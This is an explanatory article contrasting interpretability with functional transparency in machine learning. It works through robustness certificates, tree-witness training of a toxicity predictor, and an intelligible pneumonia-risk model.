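# Interpretability and functional transparency: two goals for explaining machine-learning models

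## Two goals and what each asks of a method

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, into an output, such as a risk score or a label. A training procedure sets the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, so that the outputs match a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. In a small model, a person can read the rule off the parameters. But a deep neural network stacks many layers of simple units, often with millions of parameters between them, and a person can learn little about the rule by reading those.

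People who depend on a machine-learning model may want to know how it arrives at its outputs and how it will behave on untried inputs. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand a model's features (the quantities it works with), their relevance to an output, and the steps that lead to that output. *Functional transparency* means that a model is known to behave in a stated way, at least locally (for inputs close to a given one). A model can be functionally transparent even if nobody can follow how it computes its outputs.

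If an applicant can see how many points a late payment took off their credit score, the scoring model is to that extent interpretable. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, mention another kind of assurance, which comes from a monotone model designed so that a higher income always raises the score if everything else stays the same. A bank can rely on this without understanding anything else about the model.

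In this field, *transparent* usually means interpretable. For example, *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024), a paper on models that people can read as formulas, uses "transparent", "inherently interpretable", "intelligible" and "white box" for the same class of models. The functional sense is less common and has a fairly precise origin.

### Where the distinction comes from

Tommi Jaakkola, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the two goals in a talk, *Interpretability and functional transparency*, at a symposium on 20 November 2018 (MIT Quest for Intelligence, *Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, 2018). His slides put "interpretability" in quotation marks and divided it into human interpretability and functional transparency. Human interpretability covered features that make sense, relevance (what information the model uses for a decision)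 and reasoning (the mechanism that arrives at it). The slides described functional transparency only as "guaranteed properties, including robustness". A model is robust if its output stays the same, or nearly so, under every input change of a stated kind and size.

Lee, Jin and colleagues gave a fuller statement in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (2019), which Jaakkola co-wrote. They trained networks so that, near each input, they stayed close to some simple function, such as a small decision tree. They described the benefit as "an approximate operational guarantee rather than directly interpretability", and added that a model with a known local behaviour need not be readable by humans.

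The linearity can only be approximate because a function that was exactly linear in some neighbourhood of every input would be a single linear function everywhere. Neighbourhoods overlap, and two linear functions that agree on an overlap are the same function. A flexible model can therefore be only nearly linear, or linear in most places. Lee and colleagues allow for this deviation from linearity and measure it.

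### A score that has both

The simplest case in which one can see both goals is a linear score with two inputs, *a* and *b*:

score = 3*a* − 4*b* + 5

The model answers "yes" when the score is positive. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, *a* contributes +6, *b* contributes −4 and the constant contributes +5, for a score of 7. It is easy to see that *a* raised the score, *b* lowered it, and the constant added nearly as much as *a*.

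We can now calculate how far the input has to move before the answer changes. The gradient of a function lists the rates at which its value changes with each input. Here it is (3, −4) everywhere, and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A move of distance *d* can change the score by at most 5*d*, so lowering the score from 7 to 0 takes a move of at least 7/5 = 1.4. The nearest input with a score of zero is *a* = 1.16, *b* = 2.12, exactly 1.4 away. Every input less than 1.4 from (2, 1) therefore gets a "yes".

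That circle is a *perturbation ball*, the set of all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. The 1.4 is a *certificate*, a computed result that proves a property holds around one input. Both the reasons and the certificate can be calculated by hand in a few seconds from the same weights, 3 and −4.

The certified radius depends on how distance is defined, so a claim that the model is "robust" is incomplete unless it names the distance. If *a* and *b* may each move by up to some amount independently, the ball is a square, the score can change by up to 3 + 4 = 7 points per unit of movement, and the certified radius drops to 1. If the limit applies to the sum of the two movements, the ball is a diamond and the radius is 7/4 = 1.75.

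Linear models are not inherently readable, as Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a widely read critique of how loosely researchers used the word "interpretability". With ten thousand inputs, computing the certificate still takes one division, but nobody can hold ten thousand contributions in mind. Even a reader who follows the arithmetic perfectly may draw the wrong conclusion from the weights. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

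### How a deep network separates them

Many deep networks consist of *ReLU units* (rectified linear units). Each unit computes *z*, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, *z*), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any one pattern of units on and off, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so it computes a linear function. This function changes with the pattern, so the network as a whole is *piecewise linear*. It divides the space of inputs into flat-sided regions, with one linear function in each.

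A single unit is enough to cause trouble. Add one to the score above:

score = 3*a* − 4*b* + 5 − 30 · max(0, *a* − 2.5)

At (2, 1) the new unit is off, since 2 − 2.5 is negative, so the score is still 7, with the same contributions of +6, −4 and +5 and the same gradient of (3, −4). The old calculation therefore still gives 1.4, but this is now false. At *a* = 3, *b* = 1, only 1 away, the linear part gives 10 and the new unit subtracts 15, for a score of −5. The explanation is as accurate as before for the original input, but it no longer comes with a valid certificate for nearby inputs.

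A weaker guarantee is still possible. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) computes how far an input can move before any unit switches. For each unit, the distance is |*z*| divided by the length of that unit's gradient, the same formula that gave 7/5. The smallest of these distances is the radius within which the network is provably a single linear function. In the example, it is |2 − 2.5| / 1 = 0.5. The linear formula is exact within that radius and changes sign only at a distance of 1.4, so the network's output can't change sign within 0.5.

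The true distance to the nearest "no" is about 0.81. Finding it requires checking the linear function on the far side of *a* = 2.5. One unit adds only one region to check, but *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The same paper notes that finding the closest input that changes a network's answer is in general NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A *verifier* is a program that does this search, trying either to prove a property of a network or to find an input that violates it.

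A person can read a model with one unit and see that a steep penalty starts at *a* = 2.5, but can't do this with thousands of units in several layers. Software can still compute the gradient at any input and present it as relevance scores, but the scores hold only for the region containing that input, which may be tiny. A verifier may prove that the answer stays the same throughout a ball of inputs without giving any reasons for that answer.

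*Adversarial examples* exploit the gap. They are inputs changed slightly and on purpose to make the model's output wrong. In *Robustness and Interpretability*, the talk that opened the 2018 symposium, Mądry showed a photograph that a classifier labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a noise pattern, scaled by 0.005 and too faint for a person to notice, changed the label to "airliner", with 99% confidence.

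Stable explanations don't by themselves make a model robust, because a gradient can be stable and very large. The score 300*a* − 400*b* − 199 has the same gradient at every input, so its explanation is perfectly stable. At (2, 1) the score is 1 and the gradient has length 500, so moving the input by 0.002 can bring the score to zero. Local linearity and robustness are separate functional properties, and a model can have one without the other.

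### What interpretability requires

A method that aims at interpretability has to start from units that a person recognises, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Coordinate 212 of an internal layer qualifies only if someone has established what it responds to. Lipton calls this requirement *decomposability* and defines it as each input, parameter and calculation having an intuitive explanation. He points out that even simple models fail it if their features are anonymous or heavily engineered.

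The method then has to score each feature's contribution to one output, called its relevance, and expose a process that a person can follow. Lipton's strict standard for the process is *simulatability*, which means that a person given the input and the parameters could work through every calculation in reasonable time. A deep decision tree can fail this test and a compact neural network can come closer to passing it, so the type of model doesn't determine whether it is simulatable. Much research instead offers a *post-hoc explanation*, an account built after training, such as a highlighted image or a list of similar cases. Such an explanation may be useful without showing how the model works.

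An explanation that is separate from the model may not match what the model computes. Agreement between the two is called *faithfulness*. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola required explanations to be explicit, faithful and stable, and reported that existing methods did not meet these requirements. Stability concerns how the explanation changes when the input changes, so one can specify and measure it without showing the explanation to anyone.

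Only people can supply evidence that an explanation is understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and complain that researchers mostly relied on knowing it when they saw it. In the strongest test they propose, people use an explanation while doing the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. In simpler experiments, lay people use an explanation to predict the model's output, or name the change that would alter the output. Researchers can also skip people and score a stand-in such as the number of features, but this makes sense mainly when earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding. The definition of interpretability is still not settled. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in the conference tutorial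 *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, argue for a new one in terms of symmetries.

### What functional transparency requires

A guarantee requires no test with people, but it must be worded exactly. It needs a *specification*, which states the property precisely, such as "the sign of the score does not change" or "the score never falls when income rises", and a set of inputs to which the property applies. That set was a circle around one point for the linear score, and it is all applicants for the monotone credit model.

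The choice of set affects the amount of computation as well as the meaning. In the paper on locally linear networks, Lee and colleagues use the fact that a linear region is convex, so a ball with flat sides lies inside the region whenever all its corners do. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, a diamond-shaped ball has 1,568 corners, which a computer can check quickly, but a cube-shaped ball has 2⁷⁸⁴, which is too many to check.

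Guarantees also differ in strength. The 1.4 for the linear score is proved. Some methods prove a property only with high probability, because their computations rely on random samples. Others only measure the property. For example, Lee and colleagues, in their work on functional transparency, compute how far the network departs from the simple function at sampled inputs near a given one. These measurements are informative, but they don't limit how far the network can depart from the simple function at inputs between the samples.

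Finally, engineers have to make the property true or check whether it holds. They can build it into the architecture, as with monotone models or *bounded-Lipschitz* networks, in which the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They can add a training penalty that pushes the model towards the property, though the model usually satisfies it only approximately. They can also train as usual and run a verifier afterwards. According to Kim and Doshi-Velez, an advantage of guarantees by design is that nobody needs to understand the system or even see inside it. They also list serious drawbacks. A guarantee may no longer hold if its assumptions fail, and forcing a model to satisfy one across many settings may make its predictions worse than those of a model that satisfies it most of the time.

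Functional transparency does not fit naturally into Lipton's catalogue, where transparency means some understanding of how the model works. The closest entry is *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. This is a guarantee about training, and the resulting model may still behave badly.

### Interpretability as a stand-in

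Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability as well as guarantees because the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. People want a system to be safe, fair and reliable. Researchers have formalised some of these criteria, as with some definitions of privacy and fairness, and rigorous work on them has gone ahead without interpretability. When a criterion hasn't been formalised, an explanation lets a person check the model's reasoning against it.

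Incompleteness, meaning that something is missing from the problem as stated, differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be very uncertain, but engineers can still quantify the uncertainty and reason about it. Problems in self-driving vary in how completely they can be stated. A verifier can check, item by item, a list of sensor inputs that might make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres, but "safe urban driving" has no such list and no agreed criteria. Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation because people have studied and validated the problem well enough to trust the result.

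Lipton reaches a similar view through a different argument. He argues that people want interpretation when the quantity that training optimises differs from what they care about. A hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but only productivity is easy to optimise. Being able to read a model doesn't ensure that it meets the other goals, however. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. Although everyone can see how the score works, applicants can manipulate it by asking for larger credit lines while spending as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay.

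The argument treats interpretability as a substitute for specifications that people don't have. It is a good argument, but it doesn't show that interpretability would become pointless once the specifications existed. Somebody would still have to notice when a specification was wrong, and a guarantee looks the same whether or not it covers the right property.

### Whether a guarantee explains anything

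"Functional transparency" also has an unrelated meaning. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel uses it to mean knowing which algorithm a program as a whole carries out. She distinguishes this from knowing how the code realises the algorithm and from knowing how the program ran on particular hardware and data. In her sense, a climate model full of local software patches can lack functional transparency because the patches have changed its algorithm in ways nobody fully understands. A network with a proof of robustness could be functionally transparent by Jaakkola's definition but entirely opaque by Creel's.

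Creel observes that, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining something means identifying its parts and the causal relations among them, which can't be done with access to inputs and outputs alone. A guarantee is a statement about inputs and outputs, so by this standard it explains nothing, however strong the proof.

The linear score supports her point. A second score, −3*a* + 4*b* + 9, also equals 7 at (2, 1), and its gradient also has length 5, so its certificate is also 1.4. But in this score *a* counts against a "yes" and *b* counts in favour, the reverse of the first score. Two models can therefore share an input, an output and a certificate while having opposite reasons, so the certificate can't convey the reasons.

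There is also a case for counting functional transparency as a form of interpretability. An older tradition, which Doshi-Velez and Kim mention, treats an explanation as a logical derivation of the thing to be explained, and a proof that the answer must be "yes" throughout a region has that form. The people closest to the idea have also applied their own definitions loosely. Jaakkola's slides first list functional transparency among the "many facets" of interpretability and only later set it apart. In an interview published as Martineau (2018), *Aleksander Madry on building trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Mądry described Jaakkola's approach as another way to achieve interpretability, by precisely defining the properties that make a model understandable and then training for them. In their conference slides for *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, Lee, Jin and colleagues gave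 the goal as understanding the network.

How much a guarantee explains probably depends on what it specifies. Knowing the radius within which an answer holds explains very little about why the model gives that answer. Knowing that "the score always rises with *a*" is enough to tell the two linear models apart. A guarantee that "within this region the model stays close to 3*a* − 4*b* + 5" would contain the explanation, provided that the person could read the formula and the deviation were small. A small decision tree could serve similarly in place of the formula, and would allow the model's behavior to be more flexible.

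## A toxicity predictor trained to behave like small decision trees

A decision tree is a set of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or a prediction. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether molecules are toxic, and penalised it when its predictions for any group of similar molecules strayed from those of a small tree. A chemist can read the tree, and anyone with the data can measure how closely the network follows it.

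### How the training works

The *predictor*, *f*, is the model that people will use, and it can be any network. The *witness*, *g*, comes from a family of functions the designers choose in advance because they understand them, such as linear functions or trees of limited depth. Each training example *x* has a *neighbourhood*, a finite set of examples that count as similar to it. In a time series, the neighbourhood might be the nearest time steps. For a molecule, it is the molecules that share most of its parts.

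The *local deviation* at *x* is how badly the best available witness fits the predictor in that neighbourhood:

deviation at *x* = the smallest average gap between *f* and *g* over the neighbourhood of *x*, among all witnesses *g* in the family

If the deviation is zero, a single witness matches the predictor on every example in the neighbourhood. The best witness usually changes from one neighbourhood to the next, so the predictor can behave like one tree for one group of molecules and a very different tree for another.

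Ordinary training only reduces the prediction error. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to take the deviation into account as well. The strictest, the *uniform criterion*, minimises the error while keeping the deviation below a fixed limit δ in every neighbourhood. But the true labels in some neighbourhoods may not follow any small tree, and the predictor then has to get them wrong to stay within the limit.

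The *symmetric game* minimises the prediction error plus the deviations multiplied by a weight λ. It sets no hard limit on them, so a few neighbourhoods can keep a large deviation if the accuracy gained there outweighs the penalty.

A drawback of the symmetric game is that when an example belongs to twenty neighbourhoods, twenty witnesses pull on its prediction, possibly in different directions. In the *asymmetric game*, the program still fits each witness to a whole neighbourhood, but the penalty on the predictor at *x* counts only the gap between *f*(*x*) and the output of *x*'s own witness at *x*. The predictor and the witnesses now minimise different quantities, so training has no single objective, and Lee and colleagues analyse it as a game between two players. The game is co-operative because both players gain from a smaller gap.

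Training alternates between two steps. The program fits the witnesses to the current predictor, then holds them fixed while it moves the predictor towards both the labels and the witnesses. It never needs a gradient through the witnesses, so they can be trees. A post-hoc explanation leaves the network unchanged, so if the network behaves erratically near some input, no small tree will describe it well there.

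### How large a neighbourhood has to be

Any two points lie on a straight line, so a linear witness with a slope and a constant can match any predictor at two different inputs, and the penalty is always zero. The penalty can have an effect only with a third point. In general, a linear witness with *d* adjustable weights, including the constant, can match *d* points, so the neighbourhood needs at least *d* + 1.

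For trees, the number of examples needed depends on the number of leaves, the end points that hold the predictions. A tree of depth *k* has at most 2ᵏ leaves, so up to 2ᵏ examples can each have their own. With 2ᵏ + 1 examples, at least two must share a leaf and receive the same prediction. A tree of depth three, for instance, needs nine examples.

Reaching the minimum neighbourhood size doesn't ensure that the penalty has an effect everywhere. Lee and colleagues call a size effective if, for any predictor outside the witness family, there is *some* set of that many points on which no witness fits the predictor perfectly. But a witness may still fit all the points in a particular neighbourhood perfectly. The penalty can also work below the minimum, because programs that build trees usually choose one split at a time and can miss a tree that fits perfectly.

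### Three examples worked by hand

The simplest witness is a constant. For example, three training examples with labels 1, 5 and 3 might share a neighbourhood, with both the error and the gap measured as squared differences. Without a penalty, a predictor flexible enough to take any value at each example will reproduce the labels, with zero training error. The best constant witness is then the mean of the labels, 3. The squared gaps are 4, 4 and 0, so the deviation is their mean, 8/3, or about 2.67.

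In either game, the best prediction for each example is a weighted average of its label and the witness:

*f*(*x*) = (label + λ · witness) / (1 + λ)

The witness is the mean of the predictions, and averaging the formula over the three examples shows that it equals the mean label, 3. With λ = 1 the predictions are (1 + 3)/2 = 2, (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and (3 + 3)/2 = 3. Their squared gaps to the witness are 1, 1 and 0, so the deviation falls from 2.67 to 0.67, while the mean squared training error rises from 0 to 0.67. Error and penalty summed over the three examples come to 4, compared with 8 for either reproducing the labels exactly or predicting 3 everywhere. With λ = 9 the predictions move closer to 3, at 2.8, 3.2 and 3.

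With a limit of 0.67, the uniform criterion produces the same predictions of 2, 4 and 3. With a limit of 3, it leaves the predictions at 1, 5 and 3, because their deviation of 2.67 is already within the limit. The games, by contrast, shrink predictions towards the witness at any positive λ, even where the predictor was already fairly close to it.

When neighbourhoods overlap without coinciding, as windows on a time series do, each prediction depends partly on its neighbours' predictions, which depend partly on those of their own neighbours. The influence of one label therefore spreads, shrinking to λ/(1 + λ) of its previous size at each step. Lee and colleagues prove the corresponding formulas for all linear witnesses, still assuming squared errors and a predictor that can take any value. The toxicity network meets neither assumption, so the theory indicates the direction of the penalty's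 effect, but we can't use it to predict how good the trained network will be.

### The toxicity experiment

The Tox21 dataset contains 7,831 molecules, each with 12 yes/no labels for different toxic effects. Positive labels are rare, ranging from 3.51% to 16.15% of molecules depending on the effect. The predictor was a six-layer *graph convolutional network*, which takes a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer updates the numbers describing each atom using those of its neighbours.

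A readable tree over raw graphs would be hard to write, so the witnesses took each molecule's *Morgan fingerprint* as input instead. This is a list of yes/no features, each recording whether the molecule contains a particular chemical substructure. Two molecules counted as neighbours if their Tanimoto similarity, the share of substructures they have in common, was above 0.6. Each neighbourhood had a single tree, which had to cover all 12 labels.

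The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lee and colleagues extended it to compare a witness with the predictor, by measuring the fraction of molecule pairs ranked by the predictor that the witness ranks in the same order. They compared two versions of their method with an ordinary network, to which they fitted trees only after training.

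| AUC on test data, from Lee and colleagues | Ordinary network | Symmetric game | Uniform criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor against the true labels | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Witnesses against the true labels | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Witnesses against the predictor, across test molecules | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Witnesses against the predictor, inside neighbourhoods | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |

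The symmetric game raised agreement across the test molecules from 0.922 to 0.967 without reducing predictive performance. A single decision tree for the whole dataset reached only 0.617, so allowing different trees in different places makes a large difference. The uniform criterion produced slightly better agreement inside neighbourhoods but lowered predictive performance by 0.071 compared with the ordinary network.

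The improvement in prediction from 0.815 to 0.826 doesn't support a strong conclusion. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 780 molecules, so the rarest label would have had fewer than 30 positive cases, and the published figures have no error bars. The rise in agreement is larger, and the training was designed to produce it.

The figure of 0.967 measures how closely the trees' scores rank the test molecules in the same order as the predictor does. Each molecule gets its score from its own witness, so the ranking combines scores from hundreds of different trees. The figure doesn't mean that one tree correctly describes 96.7% of a neighbourhood. About 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of two or fewer, where a tree with a single question can usually match the predictor exactly. This affected the ordinary network as well, which helps to explain how it reached 0.922 without any special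 training.

The measure inside neighbourhoods is closer to what a reader of one tree would want to know, and the score of 0.759 is much less impressive. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring formula, which, as written, gives no credit for a pair of molecules on the same leaf. In a neighbourhood of three molecules, where the experiment allowed the tree only one question, one pair had to share a leaf, so even the best tree would score 2/3. Lee and colleagues therefore advise using the local figures only for comparison with each other. Compared this way, the improvement is 0.024, which is real but modest.

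The allowed depth was just low enough for the neighbourhood's size to exceed the theoretical minimum. Among molecules with more than two neighbours, the median neighbourhood was 59 molecules, which allows a depth of five and up to 32 leaves. That is hardly a small tree for so few molecules. But when the trees were three levels shallower, with at most four leaves for the median neighbourhood, agreement across the test molecules was still 0.958, higher than the ordinary network's agreement with full-depth trees.

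The same approach worked without labels. Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 1.5 million molecules. This network compresses each molecule into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the molecule from it. Tree witnesses reduced the deviation of the compressed form from 4.64 to 3.98 and left the model's quality practically unchanged. Most of the substructures in the trees were in side chains outside the molecule's central scaffold, as expected if molecules within a neighbourhood mostly share a scaffold.

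### Paying for agreement in forecast error

An experiment on machine bearings varied the weight λ and shows the point at which increasing agreement starts to reduce accuracy, although the toxicity results might suggest that it never does. The NASA data record vibrations in four bearings. The network received 80 successive measurements and forecast the next 20, and the witnesses were linear formulas that predict each measurement from the previous two. Each neighbourhood was a window of 19 time steps. The formula for one channel has nine weights (four channels at two earlier steps, plus a constant), so the minimum neighbourhood size was ten.

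| λ, asymmetric game | Forecast error (×10⁻²) | Deviation from witness (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 8.136 | 4.197 |
| 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 |
| 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 |
| 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 |
| 100 | 9.794 | 0.186 |
| One linear formula throughout | 9.832 | 0 |

A very light penalty slightly improved the predictions, probably because it discouraged the network from fitting noise. At λ = 1, the deviation was 18% lower than the ordinary network's and the error was 2% higher, which many users would accept. At λ = 10, the deviation was 73% lower and the error was 14% higher. At λ = 100, the network had lost almost all its advantage over the plain linear formula.

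The symmetric game gave almost the same figures but trained more slowly, at 14.6 sequences per second against 20.6. In wider neighbourhoods, the witness matched the central point less closely, but its weights changed more gradually from one moment to the next, which makes them easier to follow. Lee and colleagues let users choose between a closer match and more gradual changes.

### How much of a guarantee this is

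Even with the qualifier "approximate", the word "guarantee" promises more than the experiments deliver, including under the uniform criterion.

The strict limit applies to an *average* over a finite neighbourhood of *training* examples. If the average gap between network and tree for one label is 0.01 over 59 molecules, the two could agree perfectly on 58 of them and differ by 0.59 on the last, enough to turn a "probably safe" into a "probably toxic". The limit doesn't cover a new molecule that resembles the group but wasn't in it. Lee and colleagues note that, with continuous inputs, it is generally intractable to compute the exact deviation over a whole neighbourhood. They suggest using learning theory to bound the difference between the sampled average and the true average, but this would not bound the worst case.

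The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a range of agreement between models, from agreement on a finite set of points to agreement on every possible input. A program can efficiently check whether two decision trees agree on every input by inspecting their leaves. The agreement between the toxicity network and its witnesses covers only a finite set of points.

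An average also hides how the failures are distributed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that anyone using local surrogates (simple stand-ins for a complex model) report how they defined the neighbourhoods, what fraction of test cases had an acceptable local fit, and where the local and global pictures disagree. Lee and colleagues define their neighbourhoods and plot the spread of deviations over the training neighbourhoods. A tiny fraction had high deviations under the symmetric game, which would matter to a chemist whose molecule fell into that fraction.

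Another weakness of the measure used in training is that a network can reduce its gap to any tree by squeezing all its scores closer together. This doesn't change the ranking of the molecules, so AUC stays the same, and it doesn't make the network any more like a tree. Lee and colleagues noticed this, so they evaluated agreement by ranking.

Finally, the experiment is an *ablation*, a comparison of a network with and without the penalty. It shows that the penalty works as intended, but not whether another method would have done better. The researchers chose this design because they knew of no existing explanation method for such structured data.

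### What a chemist gains and what an auditor gains

The clearest evidence that the game training improved readability is a pair of trees for the same molecule, one fitted to the game-trained network and the other to the ordinary one. Lee and colleagues let the second tree grow until it matched its network about as closely as the first matched its own. The tree for the game-trained network was compact and balanced, while the other was deeper and separated a single molecule from the rest at each question, so it amounted to a list of exceptions. A chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule raises its predicted toxicity can use the first tree, for example by testing a version of the molecule without that part.

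The untidy tree was still a fair explanation, because the network did treat neighbouring molecules irregularly. Training improved the explanation by changing the network itself. Whether that change is welcome depends on whether the irregularities were errors or reflected real chemistry. Prediction did not get worse, so most of them were probably not useful chemistry, at least on this dataset.

The tree describes what the network predicts, which isn't necessarily what makes a molecule toxic. It also doesn't show how the network computes its output, because the network works on atoms and bonds and never receives the fingerprint as an input. And when a neighbourhood contains only two molecules, any substructure that one has and the other lacks will separate them, so the substructure in the tree may be there by chance.

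No chemist took part in the study. By the standards of Doshi-Velez and Kim, tree depth and balance are proxies for understanding, and the experiment didn't test how either affects a person's use of a tree. Chemists would probably prefer the balanced trees, but that isn't evidence that they would make better decisions with them.

An auditor can compute the agreement score without chemical knowledge and, more usefully, without labels. For an untested molecule, an auditor who has a set of similar molecules can fit a tree to the network and measure the fit. A poor fit is a reason to set the explanation aside for that molecule, but the auditor can't treat a good fit as a sign that the prediction is right. A network that gave every molecule the same score would match a trivial tree exactly, and the uniform criterion had the best agreement inside neighbourhoods but the worst predictions.

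Scoring the witnesses against the true labels as well can guard against this. Lee and colleagues did so and found the witnesses nearly as accurate as the predictors. *Faithful to What?* (2025) shows why the check is needed. Its linear surrogate closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.9186, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

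*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) goes further by judging explanation methods on how well predictors built from their explanations perform. It also acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons, so both faithfulness and performance need to be checked. In the toxicity experiment, passing both checks would still leave some doubt, because the program fits each witness using the network's output for the molecule in question. A witness can therefore get its accuracy from the network without containing any general knowledge.

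### Later methods with the same ingredients

Researchers still train flexible models alongside simple ones, but often relate the two differently. In *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026) used one simple model for all patients instead of many local witnesses. They trained a neural network on records of 812 patients in Helsinki to predict death within five years of a diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They penalised the network for departing from a logistic regression based only on age and LDH, an enzyme measured in blood.

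The penalty changed the relevance scores as intended. Age and LDH became the two most important features at every weight tested, whereas the ordinary network had relied most on a different blood protein. The penalized network's best test accuracy was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the ordinary network, a difference of four of the 122 test patients. The two-feature regression scored 0.697 by itself, one patient better than the ordinary network, so it isn't obvious that this task needed a network.

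*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) also uses local surrogates but does not train the predictor to match them. In *federated learning*, many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation fits a small surrogate to the model, and a penalty encourages the surrogates to give similar explanations across organisations. By design, this penalty does not affect the main model's parameters. Accuracy matched that of standard federated training, and the explanations became more consistent.

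The design protects accuracy because it abandons the witness game's aim of making the model simpler near each input. Instead, the surrogates adapt to the model. Consistent explanations are useful to hospitals that want to compare findings, but they provide no new assurance about the model's behaviour.

Training an explanation together with a model can also make the explanation look good for bad reasons. The squeezed toxicity scores are a mild example. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that a natural-looking training objective from earlier work on explanation is ill-posed and can lead to unintended leaks of information. For image classifiers, the title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that a highlighted region can move closer to where an expert would point without more accurately showing what the model used.

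### When nobody can judge the explanation

*Building Transparent Models*, Lee's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, defends this kind of work more broadly. It brings together methods for building formal properties into models, including closeness to simple local models and certificates of robustness, and argues that these methods particularly suit tasks that require factual verification and cases where people find it hard to judge explanations, such as when a model has superhuman abilities.

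If a network predicted toxicity far better than any chemist, using regularities that chemists hadn't discovered, its explanations would sometimes look wrong to an expert because the expert was wrong. Expert approval would then be a poor test, and might even favour a worse model with more familiar reasons. But two auditors who disagree about the chemistry will still compute the same value for the network's deviation from a decision tree over a stated set of molecules.

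But people have to choose the property. For the toxicity network, they decided that the witnesses should be trees, that the trees should test for substructures, and that a similarity of 0.6 made two molecules neighbours. The data don't determine these choices. In a small synthetic example, Lee and colleagues fitted one predictor with linear witnesses and another with single-split trees. The first was close to a sloping line and the second close to a step, yet both had the same error, 1.026. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), defining any explanation task includes choosing which questions about the model matter, which simpler models are admissible as answers, and how to measure the error.

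The reply doesn't refute Lee's argument, because choosing a property is often easier than judging explanations. People can choose a property once, in public and before seeing any results, whereas an expert has to judge each explanation separately. How much this helps depends on the property. Even if a model predicts chemistry better than any human, we can insist that its answer stay the same when the same atoms are listed in a different order, without understanding how it works. It is much harder to say whether such a model should stay close to a tree with 32 leaves, because its departures from the tree may reflect chemistry that we don't yet understand.

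## A pneumonia-risk model that doctors could read

The decision trees in the toxicity experiment only approximated the network, so a chemist reading one also had to know how close the approximation was. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model made up entirely of graphs that a doctor can inspect.

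### The rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

A less accurate method in the project produced if-then rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send home patients who had been surviving because of intensive care.

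The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

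### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Each record had 46 features, including age, medical history, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings.

Logistic regression gives each feature a straight line. An *additive model* allows each feature a curve of any shape, and adds the results:

score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

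Some features matter in combination, so the training program also looked for pairs that would reduce the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave 56 terms in total. A reader sees each single-feature term as a graph and each pair as a heat map.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
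| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

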